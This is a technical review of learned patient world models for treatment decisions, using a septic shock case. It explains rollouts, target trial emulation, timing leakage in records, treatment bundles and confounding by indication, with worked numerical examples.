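# Validating patient world models for treatment decisions: calibration, distribution shift and clinician oversight

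## What patient world models do and what they would be used for

A patient world model is a computer model that learns from medical records how a patient's condition changes over time, then simulates what might follow under different treatments. It is meant to let a doctor try out a treatment in simulation before giving it. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Researchers in that field showed that a program could learn a model of its surroundings and rehearse its actions inside that model, which reduces the need for trial and error in the real world. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to medicine, with the patient and the surrounding care as the environment and the treatment as the action.

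The analogy is imperfect. *Medical World Model* (2026), a perspective article on the field, points out that a hospital has no clear reward to maximise, because benefit is a negotiated mix of survival, side effects and what the patient wants. Researchers also may not experiment on patients to improve a simulator. The model has to learn from whatever past clinicians did and recorded, which is the source of most of the difficulties with these models.

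In a hypothetical case, a 64-year-old man who has spent a day in intensive care with pneumonia goes into septic shock, in which the body's response to an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. His mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) has dropped to 58 mmHg. His blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, has reached 3.6 mmol/L. He has already had two litres of fluid. The doctor can give more fluid or start norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). More fluid may restore his circulation, but it may also collect in lungs already impaired by pneumonia. Norepinephrine works quickly, but high doses can reduce the blood supply to the fingers and gut. The doctor would like to see how the next two days would go under each treatment.

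### How a simulated future is made

In *Clin-JEPA*, Yang, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe a model that could in principle produce such a picture. They trained it on 84,497 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital.

The process starts with a short text for every hour of the stay, listing the patient's measurements, such as heart rate, arterial pressure and lactate, in their ordinary units. A second text lists the treatments running in that hour, for example norepinephrine at 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A third, written once, gives the patient's demographic details. If nobody measured lactate in a given hour, the text leaves it out, so no value has to be invented. By the time of the decision, the man with pneumonia would have 24 pairs of hourly texts.

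An encoder then turns each text into a list of numbers. In Clin-JEPA, the encoder is Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model to which the developers added a small set of trainable weights, and each list has 4,096 entries. The list for an hour's measurements is called the latent state. No single entry represents blood pressure or kidney function. Latent states are useful if patients in a similar condition have states close together and if a patient's state moves when their condition changes. Yang and colleagues measured this movement. In stays where the organ-failure score rose by at least three points over 72 hours, the patient's state moved, on average, as far as the typical distance between two randomly drawn patient states. The states of patients with a flat score also moved, by 0.76 of that distance.

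Next comes the transition model, the part that predicts the next state from the current state and the treatment. Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025), in *Beyond Generative AI*, write it in the standard form

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next state s given the present state and the action a. Clin-JEPA's version is a neural network with 92 million parameters. It takes in the demographic details and the previous 24 hours of states and treatments, in alternation, because a single hour says little about where a patient is heading. Its output is the 4,096 numbers for the next hour.

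A rollout repeats this step. The predicted state for hour 25 goes back in as if someone had measured it, along with the treatment for that hour, and out comes hour 26. Over three hours the chain is

p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂),

and Clin-JEPA runs it for 48. No new measurement corrects the simulation along the way, so an early mistake becomes an input to everything after it. There is a further catch. The formula describes a spread of possible next states, but Clin-JEPA returns only one, the expected state. If the man is about equally likely to recover or to collapse, the single expected path may run somewhere between the two, where few real patients go.

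How accurate a chain of predictions stays depends a good deal on how the model is trained. Clin-JEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of model that learns by predicting the next latent state without reconstructing the raw readings. Such a model can predict well without learning anything useful if its encoder maps every patient to the same point. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the encoder and predictor in five phases, giving the predictor a head start before training the two together. They measured the prediction error as a fraction of how far the patient's true state had moved. That fraction grew by 6% between the first hour and the forty-eighth, compared with 23% and 36% for two designs that trained the encoder first and then froze it.

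Doctors cannot do much with a latent state of 4,096 numbers, so small classifiers convert it into probabilities of events such as death in intensive care. Yang and colleagues tested 34 of these classifiers. For 18 outcomes related to treatment response, adding the rollout to the first 24 hours of history raised the average AUROC from 0.817 to 0.838. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the event above one who did not.) This gain overstates the benefit available on day one, because during the rollout the model received the treatments that clinicians actually gave in the later hours. A norepinephrine dose that doubles at hour 40, for example, is strong evidence of the patient's condition at that time, and clinicians would not have that evidence on day one.

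A counterfactual rollout predicts what would happen under a treatment the patient did not receive. To produce one, a user keeps the 24 hours of history fixed, rewrites the treatment text and runs the model again. Yang and colleagues had run Clin-JEPA only under the treatments actually given. In *Intervention Granularity Matters*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the released model, edited the treatment text at the hour when patients went onto a ventilator, and measured how far the predicted next state moved. They deliberately looked only one hour ahead, because going further would mean deciding which treatments follow. They note that a larger movement shows that the model distinguishes the two treatments, but not that either predicted response is right.

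### Two other designs, and the ordinary risk score

*EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the patient's state as the current time, the patient's demographic details, the diagnoses and a list of everything that has happened so far. A language model fine-tuned on about 110,000 hospital stays makes the predictions. When the simulated doctor orders a test such as lactate, the model generates a result. When the doctor orders a drug such as norepinephrine, the model generates nothing, but the order is added to the history and can affect every later result. Each update appends the new events to the old ones, so a clinician could read through the whole simulated stay line by line.

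On 579 held-out stays, the largest version had an average percentage error of about 26% on numerical results, against 35% for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model without this training. But the diagnoses given to the model come from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay. A simulation of the man with pneumonia would therefore start with his doctors' eventual diagnosis. This may be tolerable for studying simulation, but that information would not yet be available for the decision at hour 24.

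*CLARITY* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2025) models cancer over a scale of months. It encodes an MRI scan as a latent state of the disease, then predicts the latent state after treatment using that encoding, the patient's clinical details, the time until the next scan and a text description of a candidate treatment. It does not generate an image of the future tumour. Another component converts the predicted state into a survival estimate. Unlike Clin-JEPA and EHRWorld, CLARITY also searches for a treatment. A language model generates several drug combinations, CLARITY scores each for risk, and the language model uses the scores to generate new combinations. After three rounds, CLARITY selects the combination with the lowest predicted risk.

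Ding and colleagues report that the treatments CLARITY chose matched those in the records of a 203-patient brain tumour cohort with an F1 score of 57%, compared with 50% for GPT-5 alone. F1 combines the share of proposed treatments that were in the record with the share of recorded treatments that the system proposed. Agreement with the record cannot show that a treatment was the better one, and a system that improved on the doctors' choices would score lower for it. A blinded comparison on 40 cases is slightly better evidence of treatment quality. Two medical experts preferred CLARITY's plan in 35% of cases and the doctors' plan in 5%, and called the rest equivalent. But they compared plans, not outcomes, and no patient received CLARITY's choice.

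All three systems differ from the risk scores that hospitals already use. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, write the conventional model as P(yₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of an outcome y given the observations x so far. For the man in septic shock, such a score might return a 40% risk of death within 28 days, which is useful for deciding how closely to watch him. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is a clear test of the score: of patients given a 40% risk, about 40% should die. But the score has no state that can be run forward hour by hour under one treatment and then under another. Some scores do include current treatment as an input, but the difference in predicted risk with and without a drug reflects which patients tended to get the drug as well as what the drug did.

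### Three questions that sound alike

The question "What will happen to this patient?" can mean at least three things, and a simulated blood-pressure curve looks the same for all of them.

A forecast can describe what will happen under usual care. Nearly everyone in the records was being treated, so a forecast learned from them includes the effects of the treatment that usually comes next. Fan and colleagues warn against taking such a forecast for the untreated course of the disease. The forecast for our patient may look reassuring because, in the records, clinicians started norepinephrine at about this point. A doctor who is reassured and waits would then be withholding the treatment that the good forecast depends on.

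It can also mean what would happen, on average, if patients like him all got a particular treatment. A randomised trial can measure this because it assigns treatments at random. Records show it less directly because of confounding by indication, the bias that arises when sicker patients are treated differently and the treatment then looks like a cause of their outcomes. Suppose the doctors in the database kept early norepinephrine for patients who looked worst. More of those patients would die, and a model that learned the records accurately could forecast a worse course whenever norepinephrine appears in the treatment text. Such a model would score very well on the usual measures of accuracy but would steer the doctor away from a drug that may help.

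Lastly, the question can be what would have happened to this same man under the treatment he did not get. He received fluid and died, so would norepinephrine have saved him? Nobody can observe both outcomes in one person, and even a perfect trial does not settle it. If 30 of every 100 patients die with more fluid and 25 die with early norepinephrine, norepinephrine may save five people and harm nobody, or it may save 30 who would have died with fluid and kill 25 who would have lived. The trial result would be the same in both cases. Fan and colleagues cite formal audits which found that two patient world models can likewise agree on the risk under each treatment but disagree on how many patients a switch would harm.

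For the decision at hour 24, the doctor mostly needs the average answer for patients as similar to this one as the data allow. Authors often use "counterfactual" for both this and the same-patient question, which makes some claims sound more specific to the individual patient than the evidence can support.

### Four levels of capability

Qazi and colleagues sorted medical world models into four levels by capability. Fan and colleagues adopted these levels and added the claim a user would be relying on at each one.

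| Level | What the model does | The claim, for the man in septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting | Predicts the course with no treatment to vary | Under usual care, his blood pressure will recover by tomorrow |
| 2. Treatment-conditioned simulation | Predicts the course under a specified treatment | If he gets norepinephrine now, his blood pressure will recover by tonight |
| 3. Comparison of treatments | Sets predicted courses under different treatments side by side | He will do better with norepinephrine now than with more fluid |
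| 4. Planning | Searches for the best sequence of treatments | Following the model's plan hour by hour will safely improve his outcome |

Claims above level 1 need more than better forecasts. A model can pass every accuracy test at level 1 and still get the direction of norepinephrine's effect wrong, because forecasting under recorded care never requires it to separate the drug's effect from the reasons for giving it. Fan and colleagues make the general point that each step up adds assumptions that predictive accuracy under observed care cannot verify.

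Qazi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found most systems at levels 1 and 2, fewer at level 3, and level 4 rare. Fan and colleagues place Clin-JEPA and EHRWorld at level 2. They place CLARITY and MeWM, which simulates on CT scans how tumours respond to treatment, at level 3, and SepsisAgent, which plans fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, at level 4.

Not everyone agrees on how to classify CLARITY. *Medical World Model* treats it as a simulator of one treatment at a time that nobody has validated for comparing treatments. It adds that even the one-treatment claim still needs its proper test, which is to check predicted courses against those of new patients who received the treatment. Much of this disagreement can be resolved by separating what CLARITY does from how well it has been validated. The levels describe what a system attempts, so CLARITY belongs at level 3 because it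 ranks treatments. The evidence does not seem to justify trusting those rankings.

### The evidence so far, and use in care

Fan and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026 and screened 1,455 records. Fourteen studies met their strict definition, which required a learned model of how a medical state changes and an empirical test of that model. More than half were available as preprints. Across the wider literature, they found early evidence that the techniques work, but most studies were retrospective, confined to a single task, or preclinical.

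Fourteen is only a rough count of the field. The definition covers ultrasound guidance and surgery as well as patients' records, the screening was partly automated, and the authors do not present their work as a systematic review. They also discuss several recent models, including Clin-JEPA, that they leave out of the 14. Still, the number gives a fair idea of how young the subject is. In October 2026, *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), which presents another model that separates the patient's state from the clinician's action, noted that none of the parallel health-record projects it cited had yet been formally published.

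As of April 2026, *Medical World Model* identified no treatment planner that had been validated prospectively in patients. The closest examples it found were two small randomised trials of digital twins, simulations fitted to the individual patient, in type 1 diabetes. In one trial, with 28 participants, the share of time that blood glucose stayed within its target range rose by 7 percentage points over four weeks. In the other, with 72 participants, it rose by 5 points over six months.

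These results are encouraging, but diabetes is an easier case to model than most. Physiologists have good equations for how insulin affects blood glucose, the only decisions are how much insulin to give and when, and a sensor measures the result almost continuously. Septic shock has none of these advantages. Treatments overlap, the most important outcome is observed only once, and staff order the informative tests when they are already worried. Published results for Clin-JEPA, CLARITY and EHRWorld so far come only from stored cases.

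Clin-JEPA and EHRWorld were both trained on the same Boston hospital's database, which exposes them to distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the patients, care or records where it is used. Such a shift may have lowered CLARITY's F1 score, which dropped from 57% to about 50% when Ding and colleagues tested it, without retraining, on 298 brain tumour patients from another centre. But GPT-5 alone also dropped, from 50% to 42%, so the second group may simply have been harder to match.

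## Stating the clinical question and preparing the records

A model like Clin-JEPA will simulate almost any treatment that a user types in, so the developers of a bedside tool have to say which decision it is for. They should do this in writing before they test anything. For the man in septic shock, the intended-use statement might read:

> An intensive care doctor opens the tool when an adult first meets all of these conditions: suspected infection, mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg after at least one litre of fluid, lactate above 2 mmol/L, and no vasopressor so far. The tool compares the risk of death within 28 days if the doctor starts norepinephrine now with the risk if the doctor gives more fluid first. The doctor makes the decision.

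"Patients with septic shock" would be much too loose a definition of the study population. Howe, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), in *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, planned a septic shock trial after an earlier study of 591 emergency patients, of whom 6.3% died in hospital. Morales, Wendel-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of norepinephrine dose reporting heterogeneity on mortality prediction*, selected 4,086 septic shock patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 39.3% died within 28 days. Morales and colleagues included only patients who had received norepinephrine. This suited their study of doses but would make the data unsuitable for studying whether to start the drug, because it leaves out everyone who recovered on fluid alone.

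### A trial protocol for the septic shock decision

The next step is target trial emulation, which means designing an analysis of existing records to copy the protocol of a specified randomised trial. The developers can start from the ARISE FLUIDS trial, whose protocol Howe and colleagues published. It randomised 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals to early vasopressors with restricted fluid or to more fluid with later vasopressors. The developers need to change parts of the protocol because the trial enrolled only patients within six hours of reaching the emergency department, which would have excluded the man with pneumonia.

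| Component | ARISE FLUIDS | Target trial for patients already in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Suspected infection; low blood pressure after at least 1 litre of rapid fluid; lactate above 2 mmol/L; antibiotics started; no more than 2 litres of fluid so far | The same, with mean pressure below 65 mmHg and no vasopressor yet |
| Time zero | Randomisation | The first moment in intensive care when the patient meets every criterion |
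| Norepinephrine first | Stop resuscitation fluid and start a vasopressor at once; give 250 ml boluses only for listed reasons | The same, with norepinephrine started within 1 hour |
| Fluid first | Up to 1 litre within an hour, then 500 ml boluses; add a vasopressor once the clinician judges that the patient has had enough fluid | 1 litre within an hour; add norepinephrine if mean pressure is still below 65 mmHg afterwards |
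| Rescue | Both treatments together for critically low pressure | The same, below a stated pressure |
| Follow-up and outcome | Days alive and out of hospital, to day 90 | Death from any cause, to day 28 |
| Estimand | Difference in median days between the groups as randomised | Difference in 28-day mortality if all eligible patients followed one strategy rather than the other |

The outcome changes because one hospital's records miss readmissions elsewhere. The trial staff had patients' diaries to fill that gap.

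Both treatments are strategies that unfold over hours, and a rollout has to reflect that. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) reported that 67.6% of the trial's fluid group received a vasopressor within 24 hours, against 86.5% of the vasopressor group. The median starting times were 1.4 and 0.4 hours after randomisation. The difference between the groups was thus roughly an hour's delay in starting vasopressors and a litre of fluid. A 48-hour rollout with norepinephrine fixed at zero simulates a different strategy, one few doctors would follow if a patient's pressure stayed low. To simulate the fluid-first strategy, the software must read the predicted blood pressure at each step and add norepinephrine when the protocol calls for it, which it cannot do if the model outputs only a latent state.

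The choice of outcome can also decide which treatment looks better. Patients in both trial groups had a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital, but fluid on the lungs affected 5.0% of the fluid group and 0.6% of the vasopressor group. Blood pressure would be a convenient outcome for a simulator because it changes within the 48 hours, but even a quite accurate prediction of it could give no reason to expect that the man will live. In *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) concluded from 11 studies that early vasopressors bring patients to their target pressure sooner without improving survival when doctors use them indiscriminately.

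### Starting the clock

In a randomised trial, eligibility, assignment to a treatment and the start of follow-up (time zero) happen at about the same time. An analyst working from records has to align them afterwards, and often fails. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than three-quarters had at least one avoidable bias from a misplaced time zero.

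Suppose that 200 patients are in shock and that norepinephrine makes no difference to survival. Doctors plan to start norepinephrine within three hours for 100 patients and to give the other 100 only fluid. Thirty patients in each group die, including ten in the first group who die before the drug is started. An analyst who groups patients by the treatment they received will count those ten with the fluid patients, giving 20 deaths among 90 patients (22%) with norepinephrine and 40 among 110 (36%) with fluid. The drug appears to reduce deaths because patients had to survive long enough to receive it. Epidemiologists call this period of guaranteed survival "immortal time".

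Errors of this kind in real studies can be just as large. Hansford and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a chemotherapy question in which the flawed design gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which suggests a large benefit. When time zero was set correctly, the ratio was 1.12, which was compatible with the randomised trial.

One remedy for immortal time bias is to copy each patient's record into every strategy that it fits at time zero. The analyst stops following a copy when the patient's treatment departs from the strategy, then gives more weight to similar patients who remain, to make up for those removed. If a patient dies after 20 minutes, before either strategy's time limit, the death counts under both. This method does not address confounding by indication, which usually biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and the two biases will not necessarily cancel out.

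### Describing the treatment

"Early norepinephrine" is too loosely defined to count as a single treatment. In the studies that Hamadtalla and colleagues reviewed, the limit for "early" ranged from 25 minutes to three hours, measured from triage, the recognition of shock or the first fluid bolus. Two studies did not measure how much fluid patients had received beforehand. Four of the observational studies linked earlier treatment to lower mortality, one linked it to higher mortality, and three linked it to neither. The reviewers refused to calculate an average, which they said would be "statistically precise but clinically uninterpretable". A world model with a yes-or-no input for norepinephrine averages over these different versions of the treatment, so its user cannot tell which one the forecast describes.

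Coarse time steps cause a similar problem. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), an early attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records, divided each stay into four-hour windows. It described treatment in each window by the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose, each at one of five levels. In both groups of ARISE FLUIDS, the median patient started a vasopressor well within the first four hours. Four-hour windows would therefore show the difference in fluid but not the order of the two treatments, which is what the doctor is trying to decide. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and found support for alternatives to the usual four.

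Doses need a unit and a formulation. MIMIC-IV records norepinephrine as the base molecule, which is the active drug. Some hospitals instead chart the weight of its tartrate salt, which doubles the number for the same amount of drug. Morales and colleagues calculated that a peak dose of 1 microgram per kilogram per minute corresponds to a 28-day mortality of 83% if it refers to the base and 54% if it refers to the tartrate. At 0.1 micrograms, the gap is only three percentage points. A model trained on MIMIC-IV and then given tartrate doses would overestimate every patient's norepinephrine dose by a factor of two.

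The record must also show that the patient received the drug. Hospitals keep separate entries for ordering a drug, dispensing it and administering it. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps these entries separate when converting records into patient histories. Even an administration entry can record that a treatment was not given. One example patient in the paper has an entry for a saline flush with the status "Not Flushed". For infusions, the developers need the start, the stop and every change of rate, because a rapid bolus and a slow drip can give the same hourly total.

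### Treatments that come in bundles

Intensive care staff rarely change one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues, at Duke University, measured how often treatments occur together in the hourly texts that Clin-JEPA uses, over 945,707 patient-hours from 12,631 stays. For each component B of an intervention I, they calculated

P(B | I) / P(B),

which is how many times more often the component appears during the intervention than in general. The ratio is highest when the component never appears outside the intervention, and it then equals the total number of hours divided by the intervention's hours. Dialysis took up 40,604 hours, so its ceiling is 945,707 / 40,604 = 23.29. Twenty settings and readings of the dialysis circuit had exactly that ratio. For blood-pressure management the ceiling is 6.44, and eight components reached it: seven drugs that act on the circulation, and the norepinephrine-equivalent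 dose, which converts all of a patient's vasopressors into one figure.

The blood-pressure result is weaker than it looks because Wang and colleagues defined blood-pressure management as any hour with an arterial line or one of those seven drugs, so the drugs could not have appeared outside it. The ratio also does not show that the drugs always appear together. Among Morales and colleagues' septic shock patients, who came from the same database, 43% had norepinephrine as their only vasopressor. The equivalent dose is better evidence because it was not part of the definition and still never appeared outside blood-pressure management.

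Edited treatments have to describe situations that occur in the data, and related doses have to stay consistent. Adding a dialysis setting for a patient who is not on dialysis creates an hour that never occurs in the data. This breaks positivity, the condition that every kind of patient considered has some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. If a user doubles the norepinephrine dose, the equivalent dose has to change too, or the text contradicts itself.

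Wang and colleagues then tested whether the size of an edit changes Clin-JEPA's predictions. They found 1,089 occasions when a patient went onto invasive ventilation after at least 12 hours without it. For each one, they looked for another patient about to go onto a ventilator whose previous 24 hours had been most similar, and borrowed that patient's ventilator settings. In 1,019 cases there was at least one setting to borrow. One version of the treatment text contained a single borrowed setting, and another contained all of them, up to five. The patient's history and other treatments stayed the same. The response was

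d = ‖ẑ(edited) − ẑ(recorded)‖ / ‖ẑ(recorded)‖,

the distance between the next states predicted from the edited and original texts, relative to the size of the original prediction.

| Setting | Onsets | Response to this setting alone | Response to the full bundle | Difference | Difference after adjusting for edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen fraction | 918 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
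| End-expiratory pressure | 967 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Breathing rate | 685 | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Breath volume | 677 | 0.042 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Ventilator mode | 338 | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

Editing the full bundle moved the prediction further than editing a single setting in every comparison, and the 95% confidence intervals for the unadjusted differences all excluded zero. Adjusting for how much each edit changed the model's input roughly halved the difference for four of the five settings, but all five still showed a difference, equal to 14% to 61% of the response to the single setting. Someone who edits one setting at a time may therefore underestimate how much the model responds to ventilation.

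As noted earlier, a larger response is not necessarily a correct one. Wang and colleagues also note that single settings occur in the records, so the experiment does not show how the model behaves on impossible inputs. Their advice still seems sound. They recommend taking the bundle from the care of a similar real patient, having a clinician check it, and reporting how similar the two patients were. For the man in septic shock, the bundle would include the norepinephrine rate, the equivalent dose, the cut in fluid and probably an arterial line.

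### When a fact became known

Suppose a nurse draws blood for the man's lactate at 23:30 and the laboratory releases the result at 00:20. A doctor deciding at midnight does not have it. If the database files the result under 23:30, a model tested on the stored record will have it. EHR2Trace therefore keeps two times for each event, when it happened and when it became available. At a decision time τ it admits an event only if

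t(event) ≤ τ and t(available) ≤ τ.

In one example history, staff took samples for thyroid hormone and vitamin B12 at hour 40 and received the results at hour 48, so the software withholds both results from a decision at hour 44.

Diagnosis codes cause the worst timing errors. Hospital coders usually assign them for billing after the patient has gone home, but a careless conversion dates them to admission. Yang and colleagues measured the effect in 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients, using logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict six hours after admission who would die by the day after discharge. About 3.2% did. The table gives the AUROC and the AUPRC, which depends on how many of the patients flagged as high-risk die. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.03.

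| Diagnoses in the training data | Diagnoses in the test data | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated to admission | Backdated to admission | 0.965 | 0.654 |
| Backdated to admission | Only what was available | 0.642 | 0.071 |
| Only what was available | Only what was available | 0.829 | 0.222 |

The top row shows the result the developers would publish, and the second row shows how the same model would perform with the information available on a ward. Backdating inflated the AUROC by 0.323. It also made the model rely on codes that would be missing in use, so its AUROC was 0.188 lower than that of a model trained without backdating.

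Ignoring availability times while leaving the diagnoses unchanged had little effect, changing the AUROC by no more than 0.012. A decision that depends on the latest lactate could well be more sensitive to such delays than a prediction of death in hospital. The experiment did not involve a world model, and it included only admissions that lasted at least 72 hours, which nobody can know at hour six. All three comparisons used the same patients, so comparing them is still valid, but 0.829 is not a reliable estimate of accuracy at the bedside.

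The mistake is common. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37 of 92 published models (40.2%) that used MIMIC data to predict an event during a hospital stay took diagnosis codes from that same stay as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against this. Models that Ramadan and colleagues built from such codes alone predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of up to 0.976, and cardiac arrest and brain death were among the strongest predictors. EHRWorld's discharge diagnoses raise the same problem.

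Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each item, and publishing a short statement of when each type of variable becomes available. Flags that mark a diagnosis as "present on admission" do not solve the problem, because coders add those afterwards too. Storage times may also be missing. EHR2Trace had to treat information as available immediately for 11.3% of timed events in MIMIC-IV and for 99.8% in a set of records from Colorado, so filtering by availability can achieve very little in the Colorado data.

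The choice of patients can also leak later information into the data. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*, warn against selecting patients by discharge codes or by a ward they reach only later in the stay. They also advise against cleaning the data too heavily. If researchers correct typing errors by hand, the model is trained on clean values but receives uncorrected ones in clinical use.

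### Why a missing test carries information

The man's record contains a lactate result because someone was worried enough to order the test. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 common laboratory tests at two hospitals in which the mere presence of an order was significantly associated with survival for 86% of the tests. A missing lactate often means that a doctor saw no reason for concern. If developers fill the gap with a typical value, they lose that information and add a measurement that nobody took.

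Keeping the gap visible, as Clin-JEPA's texts do, is better, but it makes the model sensitive to local testing habits. A model that has learned to associate frequent tests with danger may overestimate how sick all the patients are in a unit that measures everyone's lactate every four hours.

*From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates three processes that produce a medical record: the course of the disease, the clinicians' choice of treatment, and their decisions about what to measure and when. Patients given norepinephrine are usually monitored more closely, so a model that simulates treatments may predict a worse course under norepinephrine partly because it associates the extra blood tests with dying patients. Developers can check for this by adding or removing a routine test in the patient's history, without changing any other value, and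 seeing whether the ranking of the treatments changes.

### Splitting the records

Developers must hold back some records for testing, and they should first divide the records by patient, because many people are admitted more than once. If a man's March admission is in the training data and his June admission is in the test data, the model may do well partly because it was trained on his earlier records. The test admissions should also come later than the training admissions, since any tool will be used on future patients, after drugs, protocols and charting have changed. Ramadan and colleagues split admissions by date and then removed from the later sets anyone who also appeared in the training set.

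To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV's curators shifted each patient's dates by a different amount, so the dates do not show which of two patients came first. To split the records by date, developers have to use the approximate range of years that the database supplies for each patient.

Albu and colleagues recommend splitting the data before any other preparation. Otherwise the averages used to fill gaps or rescale values will include data from the test patients. In a patient world model, the encoder, the transition model and the classifiers that read the latent state all have to use the same split, even if different teams trained them.

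### Checks for a reviewer

The protocol should be public before the analysis starts, which is still unusual: according to *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, only 35% of target trial emulations are registered. For the write-up, *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* presents TARGET, a 21-item reporting checklist. A reviewer with access to the protocol, the code and a sample of the data should be able to tick off the following:

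- The intended-use statement names the user, the patients, the moment, the treatments and the outcome, and it predates the first test result.
- Two people who apply the eligibility rules separately select the same patients, using nothing that became known after time zero.
- Each strategy specifies the treatment at every later hour, including rescue treatment, so that two users would build the same rollout.
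- Deaths between time zero and the start of treatment count under every strategy that the patient was still following.
- Every drug has a dose, unit, formulation, start and stop, taken from administration entries that exclude doses not given.
- Every edited bundle matches one that clinicians gave to a similar patient, and the software has recalculated any summary doses.
- For ten patients picked at random, a printout of the model's input at time zero contains nothing stored later. The developers also report how many storage times they had to assume.
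- No diagnosis or procedure codes from the current stay are among the inputs, unless a storage time proves that they were available.
- The bedside software handles missing tests and data errors exactly as the research code did.
- No patient is in both the training and test sets, the test admissions are later, and nobody used test patients to fit any part of the model.

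## Judging whether the records can reveal treatment effects

Even well-prepared records may not contain the answer to the doctor's question. Suppose that 1,000 patients are eligible, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
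| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug cuts mortality by a fifth both in severely ill patients and in the rest. But 33.6% of the treated patients died, compared with 18% of the untreated, so the raw comparison makes the drug look harmful. This is confounding by indication, which arises here because four-fifths of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with one-fifth of the untreated.

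Standardising over severity removes the distortion by applying the death rates with and without the drug to the same population, half severe and half mild. If everyone got the drug, mortality would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 8% = 24%. If nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%, so the drug saves six lives in every 100 patients.

A calibration test would not reveal the error. If a world model's latent state no longer encodes severity, the model will predict a 33.6% risk of death for treated patients, and 33.6% of the treated patients in the test set will die.

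### Three assumptions

The 24% and 30% describe the drug's effect only under three assumptions. Epidemiologists state these assumptions for a treatment strategy g, a rule that sets the treatment Aₜ at each time t from the patient's history Hₜ. *G-Net* (Li, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of infusing half a litre of fluid whenever mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg.

Consistency means that if a patient's treatment followed the strategy, the recorded outcome is the one the strategy would have produced. It fails when one label, such as "early norepinephrine", covers several treatments.

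Sequential exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment at each step is unrelated to how they would fare under the strategy:

Y(g) ⊥ Aₜ | Hₜ.

It fails when doctors act on something nobody charted. Feng and colleagues mention the family's preferences and informal judgements of frailty as examples. If the family of the man with pneumonia has asked staff not to escalate his care, he is both less likely to get norepinephrine and more likely to die. This makes the drug look better than it is, and adding more records that leave out such requests will not correct the bias.

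Positivity requires that P(Aₜ = gₜ(Hₜ)) > 0 for every history that can occur. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a creatinine above 3.0 always triggers dialysis, so it has no records of such patients going without it. Li and colleagues point out that positivity is unnecessary if the model extrapolates correctly, but the records cannot show whether it does.

Long rollouts make positivity much harder to satisfy. If doctors have a 90% chance of acting as the strategy requires in any given hour, the chance that they do so for all 48 hours is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. A database of 10,000 eligible patients would contain about 64 whose treatment followed the strategy throughout.

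### When treatment changes the reasons for the next treatment

Severity in the first example was fixed before anyone chose a treatment. In septic shock, the patient's condition changes in response to one treatment and then influences the next. Suppose that 100 patients like our man get fluid, and an hour later their doctors decide whether to add norepinephrine:

| Blood pressure after the fluid | Patients | Share given norepinephrine | Mortality without it | Mortality with it |
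|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 60 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Still low | 40 | 90% | 40% | 30% |

If all 100 patients got fluid and never norepinephrine, 22% would die (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40%). If doctors added norepinephrine only when the pressure stayed low, 18% would die. But to a model that simply learns the death rate for each recorded sequence of treatments, norepinephrine would seem to more than double mortality. Of the 58 patients who had fluid alone, 54 had recovered their pressure, and 12% of the 58 died. Of the 42 who also had norepinephrine, 36 still had low pressure, and 27% of the 42 died.

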